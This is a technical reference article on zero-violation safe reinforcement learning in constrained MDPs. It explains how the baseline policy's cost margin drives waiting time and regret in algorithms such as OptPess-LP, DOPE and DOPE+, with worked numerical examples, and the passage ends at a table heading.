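# How the safety margin of a known baseline policy limits zero-violation reinforcement learning

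## Learning under a cost limit from a policy known to be safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. At each step, it observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. Errors can do harm when the program drives a car or runs a power system, and safe reinforcement learning studies ways to limit that harm. Its strictest guarantees apply from the first attempt, and the algorithms that achieve them start from a policy already known to be safe. How fast they improve on that policy depends on how far the policy's cost is below the limit.

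### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem with a reward to maximise and an expected cost that must stay within a budget. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), learning runs for K episodes, each with a horizon of H steps. At every step the learner is in one of S states and takes one of A actions. It then observes a noisy reward and a noisy cost, whose averages lie between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to a next state with some fixed probability. The learner does not know the rewards, costs or transition probabilities at the start and has to estimate them from past episodes.

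The user supplies the budget τ, the largest expected total cost allowed in one episode. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples of what a budget might cap: the average power a wireless system radiates, and how often an autonomous vehicle brakes or accelerates. No episode can have an expected cost above H, so a budget of H or more would not exclude any policy.

Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π over one episode and C(π) for its expected total cost. The best allowed policy π* maximises R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ τ. If the learner runs policy πₖ in episode k, its regret is the expected reward it has lost in comparison with π*:

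Regret(K) = Σₖ [ R(π*) − R(πₖ) ], summed over k = 1, …, K.

A learner that never improves has regret proportional to K, the number of episodes. The algorithms discussed here have regret that grows roughly as √K, so with a hundred times as many episodes, total regret is about ten times as large and average regret per episode falls to about a tenth.

Zero violation is the safety half of the guarantee:

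P( C(πₖ) ≤ τ for every k = 1, …, K ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The user picks a failure probability δ that applies to the whole run. If δ is 0.05, then with 95% probability every episode uses a policy within the cost limit. This guarantee is much stronger than having 95% of episodes comply.

Guarantees weaker than zero violation bound a sum of violations over K episodes. In a signed sum, episodes under the budget offset those over it. Positive violation, Σₖ max{0, C(πₖ) − τ}, counts only the overruns, where C(πₖ) is the expected cost of the policy in episode k and τ is the budget. Zero violation is the case in which positive violation is exactly zero. If the budget is 2.0 and a learner alternates between policies of expected cost 1.0 and 3.0, the signed sum is zero but the positive violation is K/2. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, defend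 positive violation by pointing out that avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash. According to Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, experimenters have observed this kind of alternation in real training runs.

### A limit on the average, not on the single run

C(π) is the average cost over all possible episodes under π. Suppose that H = 10 and that a policy has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 10 in the remaining one. Its expected cost is 1.0, which is within a budget of 2.0. A learner could run this policy in every episode and satisfy zero violation, even though a tenth of the episodes would cost five times the budget.

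Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list the alternatives as separate problems. One requires the total cost to stay within the threshold with probability 1, so the limit applies to every run. Others apply a limit at each step. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) points out that a limit on expected cost per episode lets the learner enter unsafe states occasionally. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about isolated unsafe actions and therefore adds a runtime check on each action. But a limit on the whole episode sometimes suits the problem better than a limit on each step. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*,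 give the example of a drone, which can safely use a lot of energy for a moment as long as it doesn't drain its battery.

A limit on the average cost also limits how often single runs can have a high cost. Because costs are never negative, Markov's inequality applies, and the probability that a run's total cost is at least x is at most C(π)/x. Under a budget of 2.0, the probability of a total cost of 10 or more is therefore at most one in five. For rare disasters, a better approach is to choose a cost function that lets the budget limit the probability of the disaster directly. If the cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 for every other step, the probability of entering an unsafe state during an episode is at most the expected total cost. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to relate two of their formulations. A budget of 0.01 then limits that probability to 1% per episode,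 but does not reduce it to zero.

### Why the first episode needs a baseline policy

Suppose a learner must choose between two levers, one with a cost of 3 per episode and the other with no cost, and doesn't know which is which. A policy that pulls the first lever with probability p has expected cost 3p if that lever is the costly one and 3(1 − p) if it isn't. The larger of these is at least 1.5, so with a cost limit of 1.0, every possible first policy breaks the limit in at least one of the two cases. No algorithm can avoid this, because before episode 1 it has no data to tell the cases apart.

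*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) states that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can explore an unknown CMDP without violations. Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) studied a related class of problems in *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making*. They proved that any algorithm that stays within the threshold in every round with high probability has, in general, regret proportional to the number of rounds. They also showed that sublinear regret is possible if the learner has a strategy known to satisfy the threshold strictly.

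Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the mere existence of such a policy does not help the learner. Which policies are safe depends on the transition probabilities, which are unknown. The user must therefore supply a baseline policy π0 whose expected cost c0 = C(π0) is strictly below τ. The standard assumption is that the user also supplies c0.

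A safe baseline is easier to find because it can be poor at the task. Stradi and colleagues mention that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. For driving, Li and colleagues suggest a conservative rule-based controller that puts collision avoidance first and keeps to strict speed limits. However, the baseline may never visit the states and actions that the best policy relies on, and a learner that runs only the baseline has zero violation but regret proportional to K.

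### Two margins

The baseline margin is the distance between the budget and the baseline's expected cost:

d = τ − c0.

The Slater margin is the largest such distance that any policy in the problem achieves:

ρ = max over all π of [ τ − C(π) ] = τ − min over all π of C(π).

Its name comes from Slater's condition in convex optimisation, which requires some point to satisfy all the constraints strictly. The maximum is taken over a set of policies that includes the baseline, and costs are nonnegative, so 0 < d ≤ ρ ≤ τ.

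For example, suppose the budget is 2.0, the baseline's expected cost is 1.9, and the safest policy's expected cost is 0.5. Then d = 2.0 − 1.9 = 0.1 and ρ = 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, so ρ is fifteen times d.

Unlike the Slater margin ρ, which is a property of the problem, the baseline margin d also depends on the policy the user starts with. A controller tuned to earn as much reward as possible within the budget will tend to have a small d, even where much safer policies exist. The value of ρ is usually unknown when learning starts, because computing it requires finding the safest policy.

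The definitions extend to several constraints. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) defines d as the baseline's smallest margin across the constraints, and ρ as the largest such minimum that any policy can reach. It computes d from an upper bound on the baseline's cost instead of the exact value. If the user in the example can only guarantee that the baseline's cost is at most 1.95, the margin available to the algorithm is 0.05. The two margins enter the best achievable regret in different places, so a small d and a small ρ worsen it in different ways.

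### How a learner stays safe with uncertain estimates

A confidence width bounds how far an estimate is from the true value at the chosen confidence level. Liu and colleagues (2021) use √(Z/N) for each state, action and step, where N is the number of past observations and Z = log(16S²AHK/δ). With 5 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, Z is about 21. The width is then 0.46 after 100 observations, which is nearly useless for a cost between 0 and 1, and falls to 0.046 after 10,000.

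Pessimistic cost is the estimated cost plus an allowance for error based on the confidence widths. The allowance has to cover errors in both the estimated costs and the estimated transition probabilities, since a policy that is low-cost in the estimated environment may lead to high-cost states in the real one. The transition error is usually larger. OptPess-LP (Liu et al., 2021) multiplies the confidence width by 1 + HS, where the 1 covers the cost error and HS covers the transition error. This factor is 51 in the case just described. When all the confidence widths hold, a policy's pessimistic cost is never below its true cost, so any policy whose pessimistic cost fits the budget is safe to run. Suppose a policy's estimated cost is 1.7 and the total allowance for error is 0.4. Its pessimistic cost is 2.1, so a budget of 2.0 excludes it, even though the policy may be safe. Once more data have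 cut the allowance to 0.2, the pessimistic cost is 1.9 and the learner may run the policy.

With pessimism alone, the learner would keep choosing familiar policies, since the policies it has tried least carry the largest allowances. Optimistic reward counters this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward. A policy with an estimated reward of 4.8 and a bonus of 0.5 then ranks above a well-explored one with 5.0 and 0.1, and the learner tries it if its pessimistic cost fits the budget.

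A mixture policy picks one of two policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout, so its expected cost is the weighted average of their expected costs. Suppose the learner wants to try a candidate whose pessimistic cost is 2.4. If it mixes the candidate with the example's baseline, whose cost is 1.9, it can meet the budget of 2.0 by running the candidate in 20% of episodes, because 0.8 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 2.4 = 2.0. If it used the safest policy instead, whose cost is 0.5, it could run the candidate in 79% of episodes.

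S-OPS, the algorithm built by Stradi and colleagues, runs such mixtures. Liu and colleagues (2021) and Kitamura and colleagues use them only in proofs, to show that the learner has a good enough safe policy to choose from. When a deployed algorithm runs the mixture, the expected cost may be as high as 2.4 in episodes where the draw picks the candidate. The guarantee holds only because it averages over the draw as well.

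### Symbols and scale

The literature has no common notation, so the table shows how the main papers' symbols correspond. One of these papers, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026), studies how many episodes it takes to return a good policy. A dash means that a paper has no symbol for the quantity in its main setting.

| Work | Budget | Baseline cost | Baseline margin | Slater margin | Horizon, episodes |
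| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notation used here | τ | c0 | d | ρ | H, K |
| Liu and colleagues (2021) | τ | c⁰ | τ − c⁰ | – | H, K |
| Bura and colleagues | C̄ | C̄b | C̄ − C̄b | – | H, K |
| Yu and colleagues | C̄ | C̄b | C̄ − C̄b | – | H, K |
| Stradi and colleagues | α | β | α − β | ρ | L, T |
| Zuo and Stradi | α | β (upper bound) | d | ρ | L, T |
| Kitamura and colleagues | b (a floor) | – | ξ | – | H, K |
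| Liu, Li and Yang | b | – | – | ζ | H, K |
| Li and colleagues | τ | γ | τ − γ | – | H, T |

Some of the notation is easy to misread. In the paper by Li and colleagues, ρ is the distribution of the initial state and d is the number of steps that a constraint covers. In the paper by Kitamura and colleagues, d is the dimension of a feature vector, and the constraint requires a total utility of at least b instead of limiting total cost. Setting the cost at each step to 1 minus the utility converts this into a cost budget of H − b and leaves the margin ξ unchanged.

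Differences in scale cause more trouble than differences in notation. Total cost, and therefore a margin, can be as large as the horizon H, so a margin of 0.1 is 1% of the horizon in a 10-step problem but 0.01% in a 1,000-step one. Zuo and Stradi therefore divide costs, thresholds and margins by H before comparing their bounds with results for bandits, which are one-step problems with costs between 0 and 1. In the running example, where H = 10, the normalised margins are d/H = 0.01 and ρ/H = 0.15.

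Normalising the margin can reverse a comparison between bounds. With a margin d of 5 in a 100-step problem, 1/d is 0.2 and 1/d² is 0.04, so a bound with the square looks better. Dividing the margin by H gives 0.05, and the same two expressions become 20 and 400. A normalised margin never exceeds 1, so its inverse square is never smaller than its inverse. The conversion must also account for powers of H elsewhere in the bound. For example, the regret bound of Yu and colleagues has a factor H^2.5/d, which scales as H^1.5 when the margin is a fixed fraction of the horizon.

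## Why a small margin slows learning: the argument step by step

According to Yu and colleagues, OptPess-LP, the algorithm by Liu and colleagues, was the first to achieve sublinear regret with zero violation when the transition probabilities are unknown. AlwaysSafe, an earlier algorithm, also avoids violations but has no regret bound. C-UCRL, by Zheng and Ratliff, has both guarantees, but it requires the transition probabilities in advance, and its regret grows as the 3/4 power of time instead of the square root. The proof for OptPess-LP shows where the baseline margin d enters. The later algorithms of Bura and colleagues and Yu and colleagues keep the same two phases as OptPess-LP. They run the baseline for a while, then search among policies whose pessimistic cost is within the budget.

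### One episode of OptPess-LP

Before each episode, OptPess-LP recomputes its estimates from all earlier episodes. For every state, action and step, it averages the observed rewards and costs and estimates the probability of each next state as the fraction of visits that led there. It uses the same confidence width, √(Z/N), for the reward, the cost and each transition probability.

The algorithm then evaluates whole policies in the estimated environment. Let Ĉₖ(π) and R̂ₖ(π) be a policy's expected cost and reward there in episode k, and let uₖ(π) be the sum of the confidence widths that the policy meets on average over an episode. Its pessimistic cost and optimistic reward are

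C⁺ₖ(π) = Ĉₖ(π) + (1 + HS) uₖ(π),

R⁺ₖ(π) = R̂ₖ(π) + α uₖ(π), where α = (1 + HS)(1 + 4H/d).

The reward bonus is 1 + 4H/d times the cost allowance. In the running example, H = 10 and d = 0.1, so the bonus is 401 times the allowance.

Next comes a test of the baseline:

C⁺ₖ(π0) < (τ + c0)/2.

If the baseline fails the test, the learner runs it for another episode. In the running example the threshold is 1.95, halfway between the baseline's cost of 1.9 and the budget of 2.0. The test is needed even though the user has already vouched for the baseline, because the search for a better policy relies on pessimistic costs alone. In the early episodes these are so high that perhaps no policy fits the budget, not even the baseline. Once the baseline passes, at least one policy fits with room to spare.

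OptPess-LP then looks for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most τ. Ordinary reinforcement learning can work backwards from the last step, picking the best action in each state. Bura and colleagues point out that this recursion fails under a cost constraint, and that the best policy may have to randomise. OptPess-LP therefore solves a linear program whose variables are the probabilities q_h(s, a) of being in state s and taking action a at step h. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these probabilities, so the objective and the budget constraint are linear. Further linear equations make the probabilities at each step agree with the estimated transitions from the step before. In state s at step h, the resulting policy takes action a with probability q_h(s, a) divided by the total probability of being in s at that step.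 With 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the program has 100 variables.

The chosen policy is safe as long as the confidence widths hold, whatever the size of d. If the baseline really is safe, a small margin makes OptPess-LP learn more slowly but doesn't make it less safe.

### The regret bound and its parts

Liu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, OptPess-LP has zero violation and

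Regret(K) = Õ( H³√(S³AK)/d + H⁵S³A/min{d, d²} ).

Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. For margins below 1, the minimum is d², so the part of the bound that does not grow with K scales as 1/d².

For d ≤ 1, the √K/d and 1/d² terms are equal at K = H⁴S³A/d². In shorter runs the 1/d² term is larger, but it also exceeds HK, the most reward any learner could lose in K episodes, so the bound is uninformative. In longer runs the √K/d term is larger.

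The proof splits regret into three sums:

- over the episodes in which the baseline fails the test, the reward lost by running it, R(π*) − R(π0);
- over all other episodes, the best policy's true reward minus the chosen policy's optimistic reward, R(π*) − R⁺ₖ(πₖ);
- over those same episodes, the amount by which optimism overstates the chosen policy's reward, R⁺ₖ(πₖ) − R(πₖ).

### How long the learner waits

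The baseline's true cost is c0. While the baseline fails the test, its pessimistic cost is at least (τ + c0)/2, which overestimates the true cost by at least (τ + c0)/2 − c0 = d/2, or half the margin. The waiting phase therefore lasts until the overestimate falls below d/2.

If the overestimate after n runs of the baseline is w/√n for some constant w, the wait ends once w/√n < d/2. This takes about 4w²/d² episodes, so halving the margin makes the wait four times as long.

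A real baseline visits some states rarely, so the widths for those states shrink slowly, but those states also contribute little to its expected cost. Liu and colleagues account for both effects in Lemma 5.2 by adding up the overestimates over all waiting episodes. Let M be the number of these episodes. Each has an overestimate of at least d/2, so the sum is at least Md/2.

For an upper limit on the same sum, take a single state, action and step. Its nth visit adds a width proportional to 1/√n, so N visits add about 2√N. At each step, SA combinations of state and action share M visits. The total is largest when they share them equally, and it is then 2√(SAM). Over H steps this makes 2H√(SAM). The overestimate multiplies the widths by a factor of order HS, so, leaving out constants and logarithms,

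Md/2 ≤ H²√(S³AM) + H⁴S³A,

where the last term covers smaller errors in the transition probabilities. The left side grows as M and the right side only as √M, so M cannot be large. Solving for it gives at most about H⁴S³A/min{d, d²} waiting episodes. Each loses at most H in reward, and the product is the part of the theorem that does not depend on K.

These episodes need not be consecutive. OptPess-LP repeats the test every episode and returns to the baseline if new estimates push its pessimistic cost back over the threshold, and the lemma counts those later episodes too.

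The test uses the halfway point as its threshold, which leaves the learner d/2 of room to explore. Using τ itself would shorten the wait, but the learner could not mix a baseline whose pessimistic cost is exactly τ with anything costlier. Kitamura and colleagues make the same choice in a one-step version of the problem. Their algorithm runs the baseline whenever its confidence width exceeds half the margin, and they prove that the number of such rounds grows as 1/d² and only logarithmically with K.

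Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP and found that the wait can be very long in practice. One of their test problems had three states arranged in a circle, with 6 steps and a budget of 3. Another simulated media streaming over a wireless link, with 10 steps and a budget of 5. They limited the baseline's cost to a fifth of the budget, which left large margins of at least 2.4 and 4. Even so, in averages over 20 runs, OptPess-LP kept using the baseline for long stretches and its regret stayed linear. Their own algorithm, DOPE, started from the same baselines and reached square-root regret growth sooner. A large margin therefore does not guarantee a short wait, because the wait depends on the ratio w/d and the allowances in OptPess-LP make w large. Later algorithms reduce these allowances.

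### After the wait, only a mixture passes

A policy is certified if its pessimistic cost is at most τ. When the waiting phase ends, the baseline and policies close to it are certified, but the best policy π* usually is not. When reward and cost conflict, π* tends to use the whole budget. Its true cost is then τ, so any overestimate puts its pessimistic cost above the budget.

The learner can still certify a mixture that runs π* with probability γ and the baseline otherwise. Let W be the overestimate for π*, so that its pessimistic cost is τ + W. The baseline has passed the test, so its pessimistic cost is at most (τ + c0)/2, which equals τ − d/2. The mixture fits the budget if

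γ(τ + W) + (1 − γ)(τ − d/2) ≤ τ,

and the largest γ that satisfies this is

γ = d/(d + 2W).

With a margin of d = 0.1 and W = 0.5, the mixture can include π* in at most 9% of episodes. This limit rises to 50% when W falls to 0.05, and to 83% when W falls to 0.01. With d = 1.5, the limit is 60% even at W = 0.5.

The remaining share, 1 − γ, goes to the baseline. It is at most 2W/d, and each baseline episode loses R(π*) − R(π0). If W shrinks as w/√k, adding up 1/√k over K episodes gives about 2√K. The total loss is then at most about

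(4w√K/d) × [ R(π*) − R(π0) ].

The learner must wait until the width is smaller than d. Because the width shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes, the wait lasts a number of episodes proportional to 1/d². After that, the learner loses a fraction width/d of the possible improvement in each episode, and over K episodes these fractions add up to √K/d.

OptPess-LP may run any certified policy, so the linear program can do at least as well as the mixture. A mixture draws a policy once per episode, while the program's policies randomise separately at every step. Liu and colleagues use a standard theorem on CMDPs to show that, for every mixture, some policy that randomises at each step has the same expected reward and cost.

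### Why the reward bonus grows as the margin shrinks

Without a cost constraint, an optimistic learner picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward. The best policy, π*, is one of the candidates, and its optimistic reward is at least its true reward R(π*), so the chosen policy's optimistic reward is also at least R(π*). If the chosen policy turns out to be much worse than π*, its optimistic reward must have been far too high, which means the widths along its path were large. Running the policy shrinks those widths, so the learner cannot keep losing reward without also gaining information.

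This argument fails under a cost constraint when π* is not certified. Every certified policy may then have an optimistic reward below R(π*), and the learner could settle on a familiar, safe policy. It would then never collect the data needed to certify π*, and its regret would grow in proportion to K.

Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, solved this problem for bandits by making the reward bonus larger than the cost allowance. The bonus has to be so large that even the mixture, with its small share of π*, has an optimistic reward of at least R(π*). OptPess-LP uses the same idea. Let b be the amount by which the optimistic reward of π* exceeds its true reward. If the baseline's reward counts as zero, the mixture's optimistic reward is at least γ(R(π*) + b). Substituting γ = d/(d + 2W), this is at least R(π*) when

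b ≥ 2W R(π*)/d.

Suppose R(π*) = 6, d = 0.1 and W = 0.05. Then γ is one half, and b must be at least 6. With b = 6, the optimistic reward of π* is 12, and half of that is 6, which equals R(π*) as required.

The algorithm does not know W, but W and b both depend on uₖ(π*), the sum of widths along the best policy's path. The overestimate W is at most 2(1 + HS) uₖ(π*). The excess b is at least (α − 1 − HS) uₖ(π*), because some of the bonus has to cover the estimation error in the reward. Since R(π*) is at most H, the condition holds whenever

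α − (1 + HS) ≥ 4H(1 + HS)/d.

OptPess-LP sets α to the smallest value that satisfies this. With 5 states and 10 steps, the reward bonus is about 1,400 times the widths if d = 1.5 and about 20,000 times the widths if d = 0.1. The cost allowance is 51 times the widths.

With this bonus, the chosen policy's optimistic reward is never below R(π*) after the waiting phase, so the sum of R(π*) − R⁺ₖ(πₖ) is at most zero (Lemma 5.3). Lemma 5.4 bounds how far optimism overstates the reward of the policies that the learner runs. The overstatement per episode is about α times the widths those policies encounter. Over K episodes, the widths add up to about H√(SAK), by the same count as in the waiting phase. For small d, α is of order H²S/d, so the product is of order H³√(S³AK)/d, the leading term of the theorem. The factor 1/d comes from the bonus in the formal proof and from the baseline's share in the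 mixture argument. These are connected because the bonus has to be large precisely when the mixture contains little of π*.

The linear bandit algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues has a bonus factor of 1 + 2/d and no waiting phase. Its baseline is a single action with a known cost, c0, so the algorithm can use c0 as the baseline's pessimistic cost and certify the baseline from the first round. In a CMDP, however, the linear program computes the cost of every policy from estimated transitions, and c0 does not replace any one of those estimates. S-OPS avoids this problem by mixing policies explicitly and using the baseline's known cost in the mixing rule.

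Counting the baseline's reward as zero is also pessimistic. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) uses the factor 1 + 2(1 − r0)/d, where d is the margin, r0 is the baseline's reward and 1 is the maximum reward. With d = 0.1, the factor is 21 for a baseline that earns nothing and 3 for one that earns 0.9. A baseline that earns nothing would need a margin of 1 for a factor of 3. A baseline that uses more of the budget often earns more, so a smaller margin may come with a smaller loss per baseline episode. Bura and colleagues saw this when they ran DOPE from several baselines. The less conservative ones, which had smaller margins, led to somewhat lower regret, even though the bound grows as the margin shrinks.

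### A two-policy example

This example, which is original to this reference, shows both effects of the margin in numbers. The baseline has reward 0.2 and cost τ − d. The best policy has reward 1.0 and cost τ. The learner knows both rewards and is uncertain only about costs. In episode k, it overestimates each policy's cost by 1/√k and runs the highest-reward mixture of the two policies that it can certify as safe.

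Write w for the width and p for the baseline's share. The mixture fits the budget if

p(τ − d + w) + (1 − p)(τ + w) ≤ τ,

which simplifies to p ≥ w/d. The learner must therefore run the baseline with probability min(1, w/d). Kitamura and colleagues derive a general formula for the share in their one-step problem, and it reduces to this one when both policies are equally uncertain.

Each use of the baseline loses 0.8, so the expected regret in episode k is 0.8 × min(1, 1/(d√k)). For the first 1/d² episodes, the width is at least d and the learner runs only the baseline. If K is at least 1/d², the total is approximately

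0.8 × (2√K/d − 1/d²).

The formula replaces a sum with an integral, which changes the results below by less than 1. For K = 10,000 it gives:

| Margin d | Waiting episodes | Regret while waiting | Regret afterwards | Total regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 314 | 317 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 80 | 1,440 | 1,520 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |

A learner that knew the costs would have no regret, so all of the regret comes from having to stay safe without knowing them. At margins of 0.5 and 0.1, almost all of the regret comes after the wait, while the learner is already running the best policy most of the time. At 0.01, the wait takes up the entire run of 10,000 episodes. The learner becomes able to mix only at the end, so it earns exactly what the baseline alone would have earned.

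Cutting the margin d tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, multiplies regret by only 5.3, because regret can't exceed 0.8 per episode and has reached that limit at d = 0.01. Over a million episodes, regret totals about 15,900 at d = 0.1 and 152,000 at d = 0.01, a ratio of 9.5. A short trial can therefore understate how much a small margin will increase regret over a long deployment.

### What the example simplifies

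The widths in the example are unrealistically small because they leave out the logarithm and the factors for the horizon and the number of states. Only the ratio w/d matters, so multiplying the width by ten has the same effect as dividing the margin by ten. With a width of 10/√k, a learner with a margin of 0.1 would also spend all 10,000 episodes on the baseline.

The example also assumes that the width for the best policy shrinks even while the learner runs the baseline. In a real problem, this happens only to the extent that the two policies visit the same states and take the same actions. Suppose instead that the learner knows the baseline's cost exactly, and that the best policy's width w is 1/√n, where n counts only the episodes that ran it. The baseline's share of the certified mixture is then w/(d + w), or an average of w/d baseline episodes for each run of the best policy. For K =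 10,000, regret is roughly 310, 1,440 and 6,600 at the three margins. Regret still grows as √K/d, but there is no waiting phase, because knowing the baseline's cost lets the learner try the best policy occasionally from the start.

The assumption that the best policy uses the entire budget makes a much larger difference. If the best policy's cost were τ − 0.05 and the baseline margin were 0.1, the learner would fully certify that policy once the width fell to 0.05, in episode 400. Regret would then stop growing, at about 160 instead of 1,520. Zuo and Stradi mention a related result by Amani and colleagues, who obtained sharper regret bounds for constraints on single actions when the best action has a known positive margin.

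This second margin makes experiments harder to interpret. Pacchiano and colleagues tested their bandit algorithm on four actions with average costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The first action was the baseline, and the last had the highest reward. Regret grew each time they lowered the budget, which they did in steps down to 0.2. Because the baseline's cost was zero, its margin equalled the budget and shrank with it. But the gap between the budget and the best action's cost also shrank, reaching zero at the last step. The results fit the 1/d theory, but they do not separate the effect of the baseline's margin from that of the best action's.

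Finally, the example has only two policies, so the learner has to keep mixing with the baseline forever. Most problems contain other policies, and some may be much safer. In the running example, the safest policy has a margin of 1.5, compared with 0.1 for the baseline. If the learner could find this policy, certify it and use it in place of the baseline, the share of episodes not spent on the best policy would fall from w/0.1 to w/1.5.

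## Comparing published bounds and turning them into episode counts

The first algorithms to improve on OptPess-LP kept the user's baseline and reduced the confidence widths. Smaller widths help at every safety margin d, but the length of the waiting phase still scales as 1/d², and the regret after it still scales as √K/d.

### DOPE: narrower widths for unlikely next states

OptPess-LP gives every possible next state the same confidence width, so its allowance for transition errors grows in proportion to the number of states, S. In DOPE, Bura and colleagues' algorithm, the width depends on p̂, the estimated probability of that next state. The width, leaving out constants, is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N) plus a smaller term that shrinks as 1/N, so unlikely next states get narrow widths. With 25 equally likely next states, the main terms add up to 4.9/√N instead of 25/√N. In general the sum grows as √S,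 which removes a factor of √S from the regret bound.

DOPE adds a second kind of optimism. Its linear program chooses a policy together with any transition model consistent with the data. The variables also track the next state, so a problem with 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps needs 500 variables instead of 100. The pessimistic cost includes an allowance for the difference between the chosen model and the true one.

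The reward bonus still grows as 1/d because it has to compensate for a mixture that contains little of the best policy. In the running example, where H = 10 and d = 0.1, DOPE's bonus is 300 times its allowance for errors in the cost and 100 times its allowance for errors in the transitions. The factor for OptPess-LP is 401.

OptPess-LP tests the baseline before each episode, whereas DOPE runs it for a number of episodes fixed in advance, of order H⁴S²A/d². Yu and colleagues point out that DOPE's proof that this is enough episodes wrongly assumes that its allowance for transition errors never grows. Suppose an action has led to the same next state 100 times in a row. The estimated probability of that state is 1, so the main term of the allowance is zero. If the 101st attempt leads somewhere else, the estimates become 100/101 and 1/101, and the allowance jumps. The baseline's pessimistic cost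 may then rise above the budget after DOPE has stopped running the baseline, leaving the program without a solution.

Yu and colleagues fix this by replacing the sum of widths with an upper bound that depends only on the number of visits, so it never rises as visits accumulate. The bound still scales as √S. They call the problem minor. It affects the length of the wait more than safety, because any policy the program returns is still safe when the widths hold. An implementation of the original DOPE should at least fall back on the baseline whenever the program has no solution.

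### DOPE+: errors cannot be large at every step

DOPE+, by Yu and colleagues, reduces the dependence on the horizon. An error in the transition probabilities changes a policy's expected cost only if the expected remaining cost differs between the possible next states. DOPE allows for a difference of up to H at every step, which adds up to H² over an episode, but differences that large cannot occur at every step because the total cost of an episode is at most H.

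At each step, the variance of the cost still to come, taken over the possible next states, can be as large as H², so a crude bound on the sum over an episode is H³. In their analysis of DOPE+, Yu and colleagues use the law of total variance to prove that the expected sum is at most 2H². The standard deviations then add up to at most √(H × 2H²), or about 1.4 × H^1.5. For H = 10 this is about 45, compared with 100 for the crude bound.

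DOPE+ lowers DOPE's regret bound by a factor of √H and shortens the waiting phase by a factor of H, to order H³S²A/d². In the allowance, the coefficient changes from 2H to 8√H, which is smaller only when H is above 16, and DOPE+ also adds new terms. Its allowance may therefore be larger than DOPE's for short horizons, despite the better regret bound. The reward bonus keeps its factor of H/d.

### OPSE-LCMDP: too many states to list

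All these linear programs have variables for every state, so they become impractical when there are many states. Kitamura and colleagues study linear CMDPs, in which the learner knows a vector of m features for each state and action, and the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are linear functions of these features. Data from one state therefore help to estimate these quantities in other states. Their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, is the first with sublinear regret and zero violation in this setting. They assume that the rewards and costs are known and only the transitions must be learned, but they regard the extension to unknown rewards and costs as straightforward.

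The approach is first developed on a bandit problem. The resulting algorithm, OPLB-SP, described above, runs the baseline only while its width exceeds half the margin. Each baseline round adds data in exactly the direction where the learner needs them, which keeps the number of these rounds small.

OPSE-LCMDP applies the same idea without an explicit test of the baseline. It builds a policy backwards from the last step, favouring actions with a high optimistic reward and a low pessimistic cost. A weight λ sets the importance of cost. Before each episode, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

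1. If the policy with the largest allowed λ exceeds the budget under pessimistic costs, it runs the baseline.
2. Otherwise, if the policy with λ = 0 fits the budget, it runs that policy.
3. Otherwise, it repeatedly halves the range of λ to find nearly the smallest value that fits, and runs the corresponding policy.

Kitamura and colleagues prove that the policy with the largest λ passes whenever the baseline's width is small enough relative to d. The number of baseline episodes is therefore at most of order m³H⁴/d², times a logarithm of K. The search needs about H policy evaluations per episode, regardless of the number of states. It works only for a single constraint, because with several constraints λ becomes a vector and can't be found by halving a range.

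### Limits on each step need no waiting phase

Some algorithms for linear problems have bounds with no 1/d² term. Kitamura and colleagues list one by Roknilamouki and colleagues whose regret bound is of order H²√(m³K)/d. These algorithms limit the cost of each step instead of the expected cost of an episode, and they assume the user supplies a safe action as a vector.

The vector matters because a linear cost is the inner product of the action's vector and an unknown vector θ. If the user knows that the safe action has a cost of 0.4, the component of θ in that action's direction is also known. The learner can split any other action into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it, and add an allowance for uncertainty only to the second part's cost. For the safe action, the second part is zero, so its pessimistic cost is exactly 0.4 from the first round.

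For example, suppose the budget is 0.5, the safe action has vector (1, 0) and a known cost of 0.4, and another action has vector (0.6, 0.8). If the second component of θ is estimated at 0.3 with a width of 0.5, the other action's pessimistic cost is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.88, which is over the budget. If the limit applies to the expected cost of a randomised choice, as in some of the bandit versions, the learner can still choose this action with about 21% probability from the first round.

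When the limit applies to the whole episode, knowing the baseline's cost does not help in this way, because the transitions are unknown. In a linear CMDP the baseline may also be a nonlinear function of the features, so no single vector represents it. Kitamura and colleagues give this as their reason for running the baseline until they are confident in it.

### The bounds side by side

The table omits constants and logarithms and assumes d ≤ 1. The leading term grows with K, while the additive term does not. "Finite" means that the algorithm handles each state separately.

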